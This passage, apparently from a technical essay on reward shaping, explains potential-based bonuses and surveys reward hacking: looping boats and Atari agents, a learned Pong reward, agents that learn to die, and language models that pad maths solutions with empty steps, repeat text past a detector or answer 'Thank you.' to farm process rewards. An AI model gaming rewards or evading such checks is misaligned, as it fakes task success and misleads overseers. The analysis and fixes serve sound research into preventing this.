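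SimpleCrossing is the more informative of the two tasks because agents learned it well without a bonus but could not learn it with the one-sided bonus. When agents trained with this bonus always took the action they rated highest, they looped in 100% of episodes on one task and 99.7% on the other. They also had the fewest early deaths in lava, presumably because they spent their time looping away from it.

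The agents seem to have found better loops than shuffling between two cells, which could earn at most 6.4 points of bonus in a full episode, without discounting. Episodes that ran out of time earned between 11.0 and 11.5. Going three cells forward, turning round and coming back would earn about 11.5, because longer straight runs require fewer turns.

This is a preprint that tests one configuration of one algorithm on two small tasks. But chance probably doesn't explain why 20 out of 20 runs failed when 17 of the 20 runs with the potential-based version of the same distance learned at least something.

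### Deaths in the lava

The straight-line potential did not change the best policy, but it more than doubled the early deaths in lava. The increase comes from a rule that is necessary when episodes end.

The total bonus for an episode is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The agent can influence its final state but not its starting state, so the first term can change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the starting state has a potential of zero and there is no discounting, the agent receives a total of 1,000 for reaching the first goal and 110 for reaching the second. Grześ concludes that every terminal state must have a potential of zero. The totals are then 0 and 100, the same as the original rewards.

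Lava is a terminal state like the goal, so its potential must also be zero. Every other cell in the grid worlds has a negative potential, so a step into lava raises the potential to zero. Halfway along the route, that step earns a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12.

The difference disappears over a whole episode, because an episode that ends in lava and one that ends at the goal both collect a total bonus of 1 after discounting. Only the episode that reaches the goal also collects the task reward, so dying is never the best policy. But an untrained agent reacts to the rewards it encounters, and the largest of these are in the lava. During the first 500,000 training steps, 53.3% of episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 22.5% with no bonus. With the smaller view, the figures were 58.2% and 18.7%.

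The shortest-path potential, which measures distance along a route that avoids the lava, raised early deaths less, to 28.9% with the larger view and 43.0% with the smaller. The straight line to the goal often crosses the lava, which probably explains some of the difference. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the potential of cells next to the lava. This didn't speed up learning, and 56.3% of early episodes still ended in lava. A designer who wants to punish the fatal step has to do so in the task reward, because giving lava a lower potential than the goal would void the bonus's guarantee.

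### Agents that looped anyway

Three of the ten SimpleCrossing runs that used the shortest-path potential with the five-by-five view never learned the task. In those three runs, almost every training episode ran out of time, and the trained agents looped in every test. All ten runs without a bonus learned the task with the same view.

There was an obvious suspect. The potential-based bonus splits into two parts:

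γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The first part measures progress. When the potential is negative, the second part is a small positive reward on every step, even for standing still, and it grows with distance from the goal. At the starting distance it is 0.01 per step, or 3.24 over a full episode. The telescoping sum guarantees that discounting cancels this advantage, but PPO learns from individual steps and short stretches, and this version also rescaled the rewards. In the failed runs, the agent earned 2.51 to 2.77 points before discounting when it ran out of time, but only 2.11 to 2.14 when it reached the goal.

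To test this, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential of every cell except the terminal ones, which turned the reward for standing still into a penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, so the small reward per step cannot be the whole explanation. They suggest that an agent with a narrow view may be unable to estimate a potential that depends on its position on the whole map, or that rescaling the rewards may have caused the failures, but they tested neither idea. They also chose this experiment after seeing the failures, and the difference between three failures and two is too small to conclude much from.

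### A bonus as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what the bonus does during learning by comparing two agents that learn by keeping an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. The first starts with every estimate at zero and receives the potential-based bonus. The second receives no bonus, but starts with every estimate in state s equal to Φ(s).

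Give both agents the same experience. The first agent's error after a step is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second agent's estimates are higher by Φ, so its error is

r + γ max [ Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) ] − [ Q(s, a) + Φ(s) ]

which is the same expression in a different order. Both agents therefore correct their estimates by the same amount, and the gap between them in state s remains Φ(s). The gap is the same for every action in that state, so agents that choose by comparing actions will behave identically. Wiewiora proves this for Q-learning and says that it extends to Sarsa with eligibility traces, the rule that trained the bicycle.

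A potential-based bonus acts as an initial estimate of how good each state is, which the agent corrects with experience. But the agent collects a one-sided bonus again on every lap, so more experience only confirms that circling earns reward.

Bad guesses can slow learning. Wiewiora warns that an agent whose estimates start too low may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to first find the goal. A terrible potential leaves the best policy unchanged, so Parr considers the damage limited, but this doesn't help if training never finds that policy. With the small view, the straight-line potential also slowed learning on SimpleCrossing. Success averaged over training fell from 94% to 82% in one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's preregistered comparisons. Their agent used neural networks and rescaled rewards, for which Wiewiora's equivalence holds only approximately.

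Adamczyk and colleagues replace the designer's guess with a potential equal to the agent's own current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a constant. This potential changes as the agent learns, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states the classical guarantee for a fixed potential. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that learning still converges if the constant is below (1 − γ) ÷ (1 + γ), which is about 0.005 for γ = 0.99. Their best overall results on Atari games came with a constant of about 2, so the method can evidently work far outside the range the proof covers, though Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that it slowed learning in some environments.

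### Bonuses without the guarantee

Robotics is a large exception to the claim in Parr's lecture that "everybody changed how they do shaping" after the 1999 paper. Jeon, Heim and colleagues write in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used direct bonuses, which lack the guarantee. A direct bonus rewards a robot at every step for being upright, while a potential-based one rewards it for becoming more upright.

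Researchers trained a simulated humanoid to run, using bonuses for orientation, height and joint positions in both direct and potential-based forms. The potential-based version learned only marginally faster, but it was much less sensitive to the size of the bonuses, which made them easier to tune. Roboticists who have already tuned a direct bonus therefore gain little by switching. A bonus that the robot can collect repeatedly also does less harm in running than in riding to a goal, because the designers want the robot to repeat the same cycle of movements for as long as possible.

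In this experiment, Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the potential-based bonus because they found training unstable with it. They used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, which gives up the theorem's strict guarantee. This matters little for short loops. An agent that gains x on one step and loses it on the next, forever, receives x − γx + γ²x − …, which is about half of x at γ = 0.99. It would receive x by taking the first step and staying there. The one-sided bonus would give it about 50x for going back and forth.

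In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the theorem to robotics. They trained a model on more than 3,400 hours of video to judge how far a robot has got with a task. Adding such judgments directly to the reward can make the robot pursue high scores on intermediate steps at the expense of the task, so they converted the judgments into a bonus designed to leave the best policy unchanged. After one human demonstration, a robot's success rate rose from almost zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour of practice. This improvement reflects the combined effect of the model, the demonstration and the bonus.

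Language models now write reward functions too, and these need not follow the formula. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that its generated rewards lack the formula's guarantee, since they leave out the discount correction and may add terms such as penalties for standing still. It distinguishes bonuses that an agent can collect on every step, which may encourage it to delay the end of an episode, from bonuses for reaching a milestone once. A one-time bonus can't reward going in circles, but it can still reward a detour. If picking up a key earns five points and the door is already open, an agent that loses one point per step will walk up to four extra steps for a key it doesn't need. With a potential-based bonus, the agent would lose those five points when the episode ended.

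## Which other agents have earned reward in a loop?

Researchers have reported loops like the bicycle's in a racing game, a grid world, several Atari games and language models that solve maths problems. Looping sometimes earned more than the intended task would have, but in other cases the agent got stuck in a loop that earned the same or less.

| Agent | Intended task | What earned reward | The loop | What cost too little |
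|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat in CoastRunners | Finish a race quickly | Hitting targets | Circling past three targets as they reappeared | Fire, collisions, never finishing |
| Boat in a grid world | Sail clockwise laps | Entering arrow squares clockwise | Stepping off one arrow square and back on | Going backwards |
| Bank Heist player | Play for a high score | Collecting bonuses | Taking the same bonus each time it reappeared | Ignoring the rest of the game |
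| Pong player | Win points | A network's estimate of the score | Returning the ball for ever | Never scoring |
| Language model | Solve a maths problem | Every step that looked correct | Adding steps that led nowhere | Length |

### The boat in the lagoon

CoastRunners is a computer game in which boats race around a course. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the company assumed the score would reflect how well an agent raced and had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

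The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored more than it could have by completing the course normally. Its average score was 20% above that of human players. The human players were presumably trying to win the race, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well they could have scored if they had also looked for places to hit targets repeatedly.

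OpenAI does not say whether the boat lost points for fires and collisions or whether they only slowed the boat. Either way, circling earned more than they took away, so they were in effect unpenalised. The boat's precise timing also suggests that the agent had optimised its loop, which the bicycle agent probably had not. The loop depended on the targets reappearing. If each target had given points only once, the boat would have had to leave the lagoon after hitting all three to keep scoring.

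This first-hand account is a short blog post that doesn't give the number of runs, the training algorithm or any score besides the 20%. It is good evidence that an agent behaved this way, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind describe the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. This description is useful, but making the reward potential-based would not have been enough to fix the fault. OpenAI mentions no points for finishing the race. If there were none, a potential-based bonus for targets would have made every route worth the same, because there would have been no other reward to preserve. The designers would also have had to reward the boat for finishing.

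### Eight squares and four arrows

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) rebuilt the boat race in a form small enough to work out by hand. The boat moves on a ring of eight squares around a wall. The middle square on each side has an arrow pointing clockwise, and the boat earns 3 points whenever it enters one of these squares in the direction of the arrow. It loses 1 point on every step, and an episode lasts 100 steps. The designers want the boat to sail clockwise laps. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts clockwise movement minus anticlockwise movement.

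A lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4 points. The boat can also step backwards off an arrow square, losing 1 point, then forward onto it again, gaining 3 − 1 = 2. This earns 1 point in two steps. Both behaviours earn half a point per step, or 50 points in an episode that starts in a corner.

A boat sailing laps receives +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on, and a boat stepping back and forth receives the same sequence. Because their rewards match at every step as well as in total, no discount factor can make one behavior worth more than the other.

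Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, using 20 random seeds for each and a million steps per run. They dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms earned high reward but learned to move back and forth instead of completing the race. The paper shows the scores only as curves, but the environment is public and simple enough for anyone to check the reward totals.

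The agents may have dithered because dithering and racing earn the same reward, and more policies dither than race. From an arrow square, the boat can go on to the next corner or back to the previous one, and from either corner it can earn another 3 points in one step. It sails laps only if it goes on from all four arrow squares. If training settled each of these choices at random, with equal odds, only one policy in 16 would sail laps.

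Even a tiny extra penalty for reversing would break the tie. For example, if the boat lost 3 points for backing off an arrow square, it would lose 2 points overall by stepping off and on again, while a lap would still earn 4.

Leike and colleagues observe that the reward isn't potential-based, which explains why the boat moves back and forth. But a potential that depended only on the boat's position could not reward laps either, because the intended task is a loop and the bonuses would cancel out over each lap. The reward for completing a lap has to come from the task, or from a potential that also counts laps.

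Researchers still use the boat race as a test. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) trained its well-behaved starting agents on the hidden score, because an agent trained on the visible reward alone finds the exploit by itself. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes the race in a set of tests for language models.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives a language model the map and the rules as text and tells it to maximise reward over 20 steps. Completing laps and stepping back and forth both earn 10 points in that time, and the only clues to which one the designers want are the name of the game and the arrows. Leike and colleagues concede that such a test can seem unfair, since the agent cannot know that stepping back and forth is wrong. They defend it by arguing that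 designers of real systems are likely to make the same kind of mistake, and that an agent should follow the spirit of its objective.

### A bonus that came back

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained agents on 61 Atari games for *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* and found that several agents spent their whole training in a loop. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level. The agent took the same bonus over and over until the game timed out, and never reached a good score.

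The paper reports "a very similar behaviour" in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. In one retelling, the Elevator Action agent kills the first enemy again and again, but the paper's discussion of loops mentions no enemy and describes only the Bank Heist bonus in any detail.

Toromanoff and colleagues call these loops sub-optimal, meaning that the agent could have earned more by playing properly. The Bank Heist agent stayed in such a loop, whereas the CoastRunners boat scored more by looping than it would have by racing. An agent can stay in a loop that earns small, regular rewards if its random exploration seldom leads to anything better.

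The training method may have encouraged the loops. It clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, which puts games with different scoring systems on a common scale but also makes a reward of 300 count the same as a reward of 1. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, so the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one. Likewise, a small bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly counts as much each time as a large reward for finishing a level. The Bank Heist loop scored poorly in the game, but it may have done better in the clipped rewards that the agent received.

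Their rules for ending an episode would not have stopped a loop either. They replaced the usual 30-minute limit with one of 100 hours, and ended an episode early only if the agent went five minutes without a reward, which never happens to an agent that keeps collecting a bonus.

The evidence for these loops is one paragraph in the paper's conclusion, with no scores or count of how many runs looped. Most games had only one training run per algorithm, because each run took nearly a week on one graphics processor. Loops appeared in five games, so the Bank Heist result is unlikely to be a fluke, but this doesn't show that another run on the same game would loop.

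### Rallies without end

In the games so far, people wrote the rule that gave out points. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had a neural network learn the rule instead. A judge compares pairs of short clips of the agent's play and picks the better one. The network fits a reward function to these comparisons, and the agent trains on the network's output. The judge normally keeps comparing new clips as the agent improves.

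In one experiment, the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score any. It returned the ball in long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events indefinitely.

Christiano and colleagues built the method for human judges, but in this experiment a program with access to the true score supplied the roughly 5,500 comparisons. Human error therefore can't explain the rallies, although the story is often used as an example of a reward learned from human judgements.

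They attribute the failure to changes in the situations the agent encounters as it learns, which left the network with only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, so early clips presumably teach the network a lot about losing and little about winning. If the network had learned to deduct a point for each missed ball and give nothing for a point won, an endless rally would return zero, the highest possible total.

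Under that reward function, the rally would not be a reward loop in the strict sense, because the agent would earn nothing by continuing it. The agent would only avoid a loss, as it did by staying upright in the bicycle's balancing task. Christiano and colleagues do not report the rewards that the network assigned during a rally, so the network may also have given a small reward for each return of the ball.

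When the comparisons continued throughout training, 3,300 were enough for the Pong agent to match or come close to one trained on the true score. OpenAI had suggested in its post on CoastRunners that a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Judging by the Pong experiment, some of that feedback would have to arrive after the agent had begun to do the wrong thing.

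*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added recordings of expert play to the comparisons. Its agents reached superhuman scores on two of nine Atari games without seeing the games' rewards, but the paper, too, reports some cases of reward hacking.

### Steps that lead nowhere

The problem has returned in a new form with language models. A model solves a maths problem by writing out a series of steps, and a reward for the correct answer arrives only at the end. Designers can add a process reward, which scores each step, usually with a second model trained to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. If training adds up the scores, every extra step with a positive score raises the total.

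In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters 5 points for a correct answer and up to 1 point for each step. Six idle steps scoring 0.9 each therefore earned 5.4 points, more than the 5 for solving the problem.

The model learned to write many more than six steps. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote short steps such as "Understand pattern", "Establish formula" and "Solve", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98 but contained no mathematics. Later steps consisted of a single word or an emoji. Even the step "nothing" scored 0.13. The whole response earned 146 points, so it must have had more than 140 steps.

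The scoring model gave high scores to steps that added nothing, partly because of how the researchers trained it. They took partial solutions and had another language model complete each one eight times. If any of the eight attempts reached the right answer, they labelled the latest step as correct. A step that adds nothing to a sound partial solution leaves it as easy to complete as before, so it also gets labelled correct. The agent's training then used the scores as a measure of how much each step helped, although they only indicated whether a step was wrong.

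Before this training, the model solved 24.9% of the problems in MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%. Adding the summed process reward lowered accuracy to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems, and further with more training.

### Subtracting the next score

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces any positive result with zero. Steps that score above the threshold then earn nothing and steps below it lose points, so adding steps never raises the total. The second, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's score.

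The first five steps of the response about the number sequence scored 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93. The table gives the total process reward for these five steps, with and without ten more, using an invented threshold of 0.9 for Clip. The last column gives the trained models' accuracy on MATH.

| Process reward | Five steps | Plus ten steps scoring 0.90 | Plus ten steps scoring 0.13 | Accuracy |
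|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 4.78 | 13.78 | 6.08 | 11.2% |
| Clip | 0 | 0 | −7.70 | 30.3% |
| Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 30.7% |

Delta works by the same cancellation as potential-based shaping. Call the scores r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. The first step earns r₁ − r₂, the second r₂ − r₃, and so on. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets no process reward because the reward for a correct answer covers it. A five-step solution therefore earns

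(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₄) + r₄ = r₁

and a solution with a hundred steps also earns r₁. In the language of shaping, γ is 1 and the potential of a partial solution is minus its latest score, so that the change in potential from one step to the next is r₁ − r₂.

Delta only partly resembles a potential-based bonus, because it gives the model r₃ − r₄ for writing the third step rather than the fourth. The timing matters because training judges each step by the rewards from that step onwards. Under Delta, the process rewards from the third step onwards add up to r₃, the third step's own score, so the model still benefits from writing a step that the scoring model rates highly. With a potential-based bonus, they would add up to a number already fixed by the earlier steps, so the choice of third step could not change it.

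Delta therefore doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same, but it gives the model some guidance about individual steps and keeps that guidance from adding up as the response gets longer.

Gao and colleagues also tested two simpler ideas on solutions they had padded by hand. One was to deduct a fixed amount per step, and the other was to divide the rewards by the number of steps. With either one, a padded solution could still get a higher return than the original. A fixed deduction, like the penalty for dumping dirt, has to exceed what the behaviour earns. If idle steps score 0.9, a deduction above 0.9 makes nearly every useful step lose points too.

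Clip and Delta together raised accuracy to 31.4%, less than a point above rewarding correct answers alone. Across the six models that Gao and colleagues trained, with up to 7 billion parameters, the combination's effect on MATH accuracy ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 points relative to that baseline. Clip and Delta clearly prevented the damage, but these results don't show whether the process reward was worth adding.

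*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes several ways of splitting a response into steps and several ways of scoring those steps, including a language model as judge and rules that checked intermediate values. None was effective on either of two datasets with any of three sizes of model. Scores that seemed plausible for linear algebra also differed greatly from those needed for logic.

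Agents that use tools can also earn reward in a loop if their designers reward each successful call. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a search earns 0.1 points when it returns results, a correct answer earns 1 point, and answering ends the episode. Eleven copies of the same search earn more than the answer, and an agent with time for more searches gains by delaying its answer. Rewarding only the first copy would stop exact repetition, but the agent could still earn points by changing one word in each query.

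### Scoring a solution by its worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to adding up the scores for each reasoning step. The team trained their scoring model on steps that people had marked as right or wrong, and it gave incorrect steps negative scores. Training on the summed scores still collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the language model's average over five sets of maths problems had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

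In one example, a response has three steps of planning followed by six steps of solution, some of them wrong. The planning steps score well and the wrong steps score badly, so training makes planning more likely and solving less likely. The model learns to plan a solution without carrying it out. As with the idle steps in the earlier experiment, the reward comes from text that is hard to fault.

Cheng and colleagues score a solution by the minimum of its step scores instead of their sum. A solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 has a sum of 2.4 and a minimum of 0.7. Adding ten idle steps at 0.9 raises the sum to 11.4 but leaves the minimum at 0.7. During training, every step up to and including the worst one receives this minimum, and the steps after it receive nothing.

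With this change, training on process rewards alone averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on correct answers alone. A mixture of the two, in which only a tenth of the problems came with an answer to check against, averaged 53.3%. Almost all of the mixture's advantage on this model came from one of the five problem sets, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two methods scored 60%. On the other four sets, the three methods averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. The mixture's advantage was broader on another model, Qwen2.5-7B. The figures for all methods come from the best saved version of each model.

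Checking answers did not prevent repetition. In a run that combined rewards for correct answers with doubled process rewards, long and highly repetitive responses began to appear among the correct ones at step 361. The answer checker accepted them because it checked only the answer, and the scoring model's training data contained no such repetition. By step 365 training had collapsed. Cheng and colleagues tried using a measure of repeated text to find these responses and withhold the reward for their correct answers, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the measure did not detect.

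Using the minimum also favors short responses, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it. When Cheng and colleagues trained on process rewards alone, the model eventually began to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. This happened at training step 270 in the run they plotted, and the same failure appeared in every experiment without answer checking. The scoring model reads a response from beginning to end, so it cannot detect that no solution will follow "Thank you." and gives it a high score, which the model being trained keeps by stopping there.

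## Why do some agents learn to die?

Some agents learn to fall over, crash or lose a life when they could have avoided it. Death here means reaching a terminal state that the designers wanted the agent to avoid, or losing one of several lives in a game. Dying can raise the agent's return in two ways. If the agent loses points on every step, dying stops the losses. If the game returns the agent to a place where points are easy to get after it dies, the agent can collect them again.

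### When dying is cheaper than carrying on

Suppose an agent loses c points per step and has T steps still to go. At the end it can expect V points, meaning the size of the prize multiplied by the chance of getting it. It can also die at once, at a cost of P points. Carrying on returns V − cT and dying returns −P, so dying is better when

cT − V > P

The vacuum cleaner near the stairs scored higher by falling. It avoided 28 points in time-step penalties and lost the 10 points it could have earned for dirt, so only a penalty of more than 18 points for falling would have kept it off the stairs.

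Discounting shrinks both the later losses and the prize, but it usually shrinks the prize more because the prize comes last. Suppose an agent loses 0.1 points per step and has 300 steps to go before a guaranteed prize of 40 points. Without discounting, it should carry on, because its return would be 40 − 30 = 10 points. At γ = 0.99, the losses add up to about 9.5 points and the prize is worth about 2, so dying is better unless the penalty for it is more than about 7.5 points.

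Designers can use the same arithmetic to set a large enough penalty for dying. However long the task, discounted losses of c per step never exceed c ÷ (1 − γ), which is 10 points in this example. If the penalty for dying is larger than that, and the agent faces nothing worse than the step penalty by staying alive, dying is never the best policy.

An agent in training may still favour death, because T and V depend on how skilled it is. If it reaches the 40-point prize only one time in twenty, V is 2 before discounting, and its expected number of steps may be as high as the time limit. Dying can then score better than anything the agent currently knows how to do, even though a skilled agent would earn more by living. Dying early also deprives the agent of the practice that would have made it skilled.

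### Eleven squares and two exits

Russell and Norvig's textbook illustrates the effect of the step reward with a grid four squares wide and three high. One square in the middle is blocked. The top right-hand square is an exit worth +1, the square below it is an exit worth −1, and the agent starts in the bottom left-hand corner. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise slips to one side or the other. An agent that hits a wall stays where it is.

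The best policy depends on the reward for each move. The textbook's fourth edition picks out four ranges, and solving the grid's equations gives the same limits. (Earlier editions print slightly different numbers.)

| Reward per move | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6497 | Head for the nearest exit, even the bad one |
| −0.7311 to −0.4526 | Take the short route past the bad exit, and walk into it from the square below |
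| −0.0274 to 0 | Avoid any chance of slipping into the bad exit |
| Above 0 | Never leave |

The condition roughly predicts these limits. From the square below the bad exit, the agent can reach the bad exit in one move or the good exit in four. It loses 1 point at the bad exit and gains 1 at the good one. Without slips, dying is better when 3c − 1 > 1, where c is the penalty per move, so c must be more than about 0.67 points. The true limit is 0.4526 because slips make the longer route take more moves on average and may land the agent in the bad exit anyway.

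From the square to the left of the bad exit, the good exit is only one move farther away than the bad one, so the penalty per move has to be much higher before the agent chooses the bad exit instead. That threshold is 1.6497 points with slips and would be 2 points without them.

At the other extreme, when the penalty for each move is less than 0.0274 points, the agent can waste moves to avoid the bad exit. In the same square beside that exit, it pushes against the blocked square to its left. Most of these moves leave it where it is, and a slip can only carry it up or down, away from the bad exit.

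In all four ranges the designers want the same thing, and the exits are worth the same. Only the price of a move changes.

### Wolves and boulders

A widely shared story describes a student's game in which wolves chase sheep among boulders. In the usual retelling, a wolf earns 10 points for catching a sheep, loses 1 for hitting a boulder, which ends its run, and loses 0.1 for every second of a 20-second chase. A wolf that catches nothing loses 2 points over the full chase, so it loses less by hitting a boulder early. After long training, the wolves ran into the boulders.

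A wolf loses 2 points if it chases sheep and catches nothing, and 1 point if it hits a boulder. By the formula, hitting a boulder is better when 0.1 × 20 − V > 1, which means V is below 1 point and the wolf has less than about a 10% chance of catching a sheep. A competent wolf should therefore hunt, but a beginner does better on average by hitting the nearest boulder, and if it does that, it doesn't learn to hunt.

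People shared the wolf story as a parable about giving up, and its reward values come from those retellings rather than from a published experiment. The story is therefore poor evidence of what trained agents do, though it is useful for working through the reward arithmetic. Raising the boulder penalty above 2 points would remove the incentive to hit the boulder, even for a wolf that never catches anything.

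The condition would also apply to a language-model agent that loses points for each turn it takes. Suppose, with invented figures, that each turn deducts 0.02 points, a solved problem earns 1 point, and the agent can give up at any time without penalty. With 50 turns still to go, carrying on loses a full point, so even an agent with a 90% chance of success does better to stop. Giving up is the right decision if the penalty reflects what each turn really costs the agent's owner, but if the designers added it only to discourage rambling, they have accidentally made quitting score higher than continuing.

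### Robots that could gain by falling

Walking robots are a practical case, because their reward functions often contain many small penalties. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of simulated copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, at the same time. Of the nine terms in the reward function, two reward the robot for moving and turning at the commanded speeds, and one rewards long steps. The other six penalize bouncing, tilting, sudden joint movements, high torques, abrupt changes of command and knocks to the legs.

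None of the nine terms mentions falling. If the robot's body touches the ground, the simulator ends the episode and starts the robot again.

A robot that follows its commands perfectly earns 1.5 points per second from the two speed terms. A beginner that is told to walk at one metre per second but stays in place earns only 0.02 points per second for forward speed, plus up to 0.5 for keeping the right heading. If it also bounces up and down at half a metre per second, it loses a full point per second. Even without the other penalties, it then loses about 0.48 points for every second it stays on its feet, and falling ends these losses without incurring a penalty.

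At 50 steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, those losses add up to about one point if they continue forever. If the penalty for falling were larger than that, this particular beginner would stay up.

Rudin and colleagues treat running out of time differently from falling. When a robot reaches the 20-second limit, the training code adds an estimate of the reward it would have earned by continuing. The time limit therefore brings no relief to a robot that is losing points. A fall gets no such addition, which is correct, since a robot that has fallen really has stopped earning. But it leaves falling as the one way out. (The correction for time limits is worth having for other reasons. Without it, total reward was 10–20% lower.)

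The robots learned to walk. In simulation they climbed stairs with steps of up to 20 centimetres almost every time, and the policy also worked on a real ANYmal. If falling ever increased a robot's total reward in this experiment, it probably did so only early in training. Rudin and colleagues tuned the reward weights before they got a policy fit for the real robot. They report dragging legs and odd body heights along the way, but no robots that learned to fall.

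One safeguard is to clip negative totals, so that a step counts as zero when its penalties exceed its rewards. Every step is then worth at least zero, so staying up can never be worse than falling. Rudin and colleagues' paper doesn't mention clipping, but the *legged robot config* documentation for LeggedGym-Ex, a package derived from their code, lists a setting called "only_positive_rewards" that is on by default, and the name suggests this kind of clipping.

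Clipping counts a slightly clumsy step and a disastrous one both as zero, so a beginner learns nothing from the difference. Like the one-sided progress bonus, it also keeps gains and discards losses. A robot that alternates between rewards of +3 and −3 earns nothing in total, but after clipping it averages 1.5 points per step, more than a robot that earns a steady 1. This is a possible fault rather than a reported one, and it would matter most for a robot that can set up a good step by taking a terrible one.

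### Paying an agent to stay alive

Another common repair is a survival bonus, a fixed reward b for every step before the episode ends. Over T steps it adds up to

b + γb + … + γᵀ⁻¹b = b ÷ (1 − γ) − γᵀb ÷ (1 − γ)

A bonus of b per step adds a constant to the return, the same for every policy, and subtracts a penalty of b ÷ (1 − γ) when the episode ends, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 per step therefore has the same effect as a 10-point penalty for ending the episode.

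The bonus acts as a penalty on every ending, including success. This causes no problem for a hopping robot, whose episodes end early only when it falls. But when a task ends once the agent reaches a goal, the bonus gives the agent a reason to avoid reaching it.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found both problems in adversarial imitation learning, which has no hand-written reward function. The agent learns from recordings of an expert. A second network, the discriminator, gives each action a score D between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be the expert's. The agent's reward can be calculated from D in several ways.

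One version of the reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and another is log D, which is never positive. Both rise as the agent acts more like the expert. Because the agent receives zero reward once the episode ends, the first version gives it an incentive to keep the episode going, whatever it does, while the second gives it an incentive to end the episode.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first fault with a three-state example. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. A well-trained discriminator gives the backward step a reward of almost zero, since the expert never takes it. It gives about 0.30 for each step from 1 to 2 and 0.48 for the step to the goal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.77 and the detour earns 1.06.

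The expert's route would earn the most only if the reward for the step from 1 to 2 were less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal. In the example it is 63%, so the agent, which imitates the expert's first step well, earns more by taking that step twice than by following the expert's route.

In one test they showed how much of the method's success could come from the reward's sign alone. They replaced the discriminator with one that had learned nothing and gave 0.5 to everything, so the agent received the same positive reward on every step and saw no demonstrations. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this constant reward for staying up was enough for the agent to score around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

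A third version subtracts log(1 − D) from log D, so the reward can be positive or negative. Early in training, the discriminator easily tells a beginner from an expert, so nearly all the rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly end the episode early to avoid further penalties. As with the wolf, the reward function doesn't favour death once the agent is skilled, but it does while the agent is a beginner.

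One fix is to stop assuming that the end of an episode is worth zero. The agent enters an added state when the episode ends and never leaves it, and the discriminator scores that state like any other. If r(end) is the learned reward for that state and γ is the discount factor, finishing is worth an extra γr(end) ÷ (1 − γ). The learned reward is high when the expert finishes quickly and the agent is slow, because being finished then looks like expert behaviour, and low when the agent falls but the expert stays upright.

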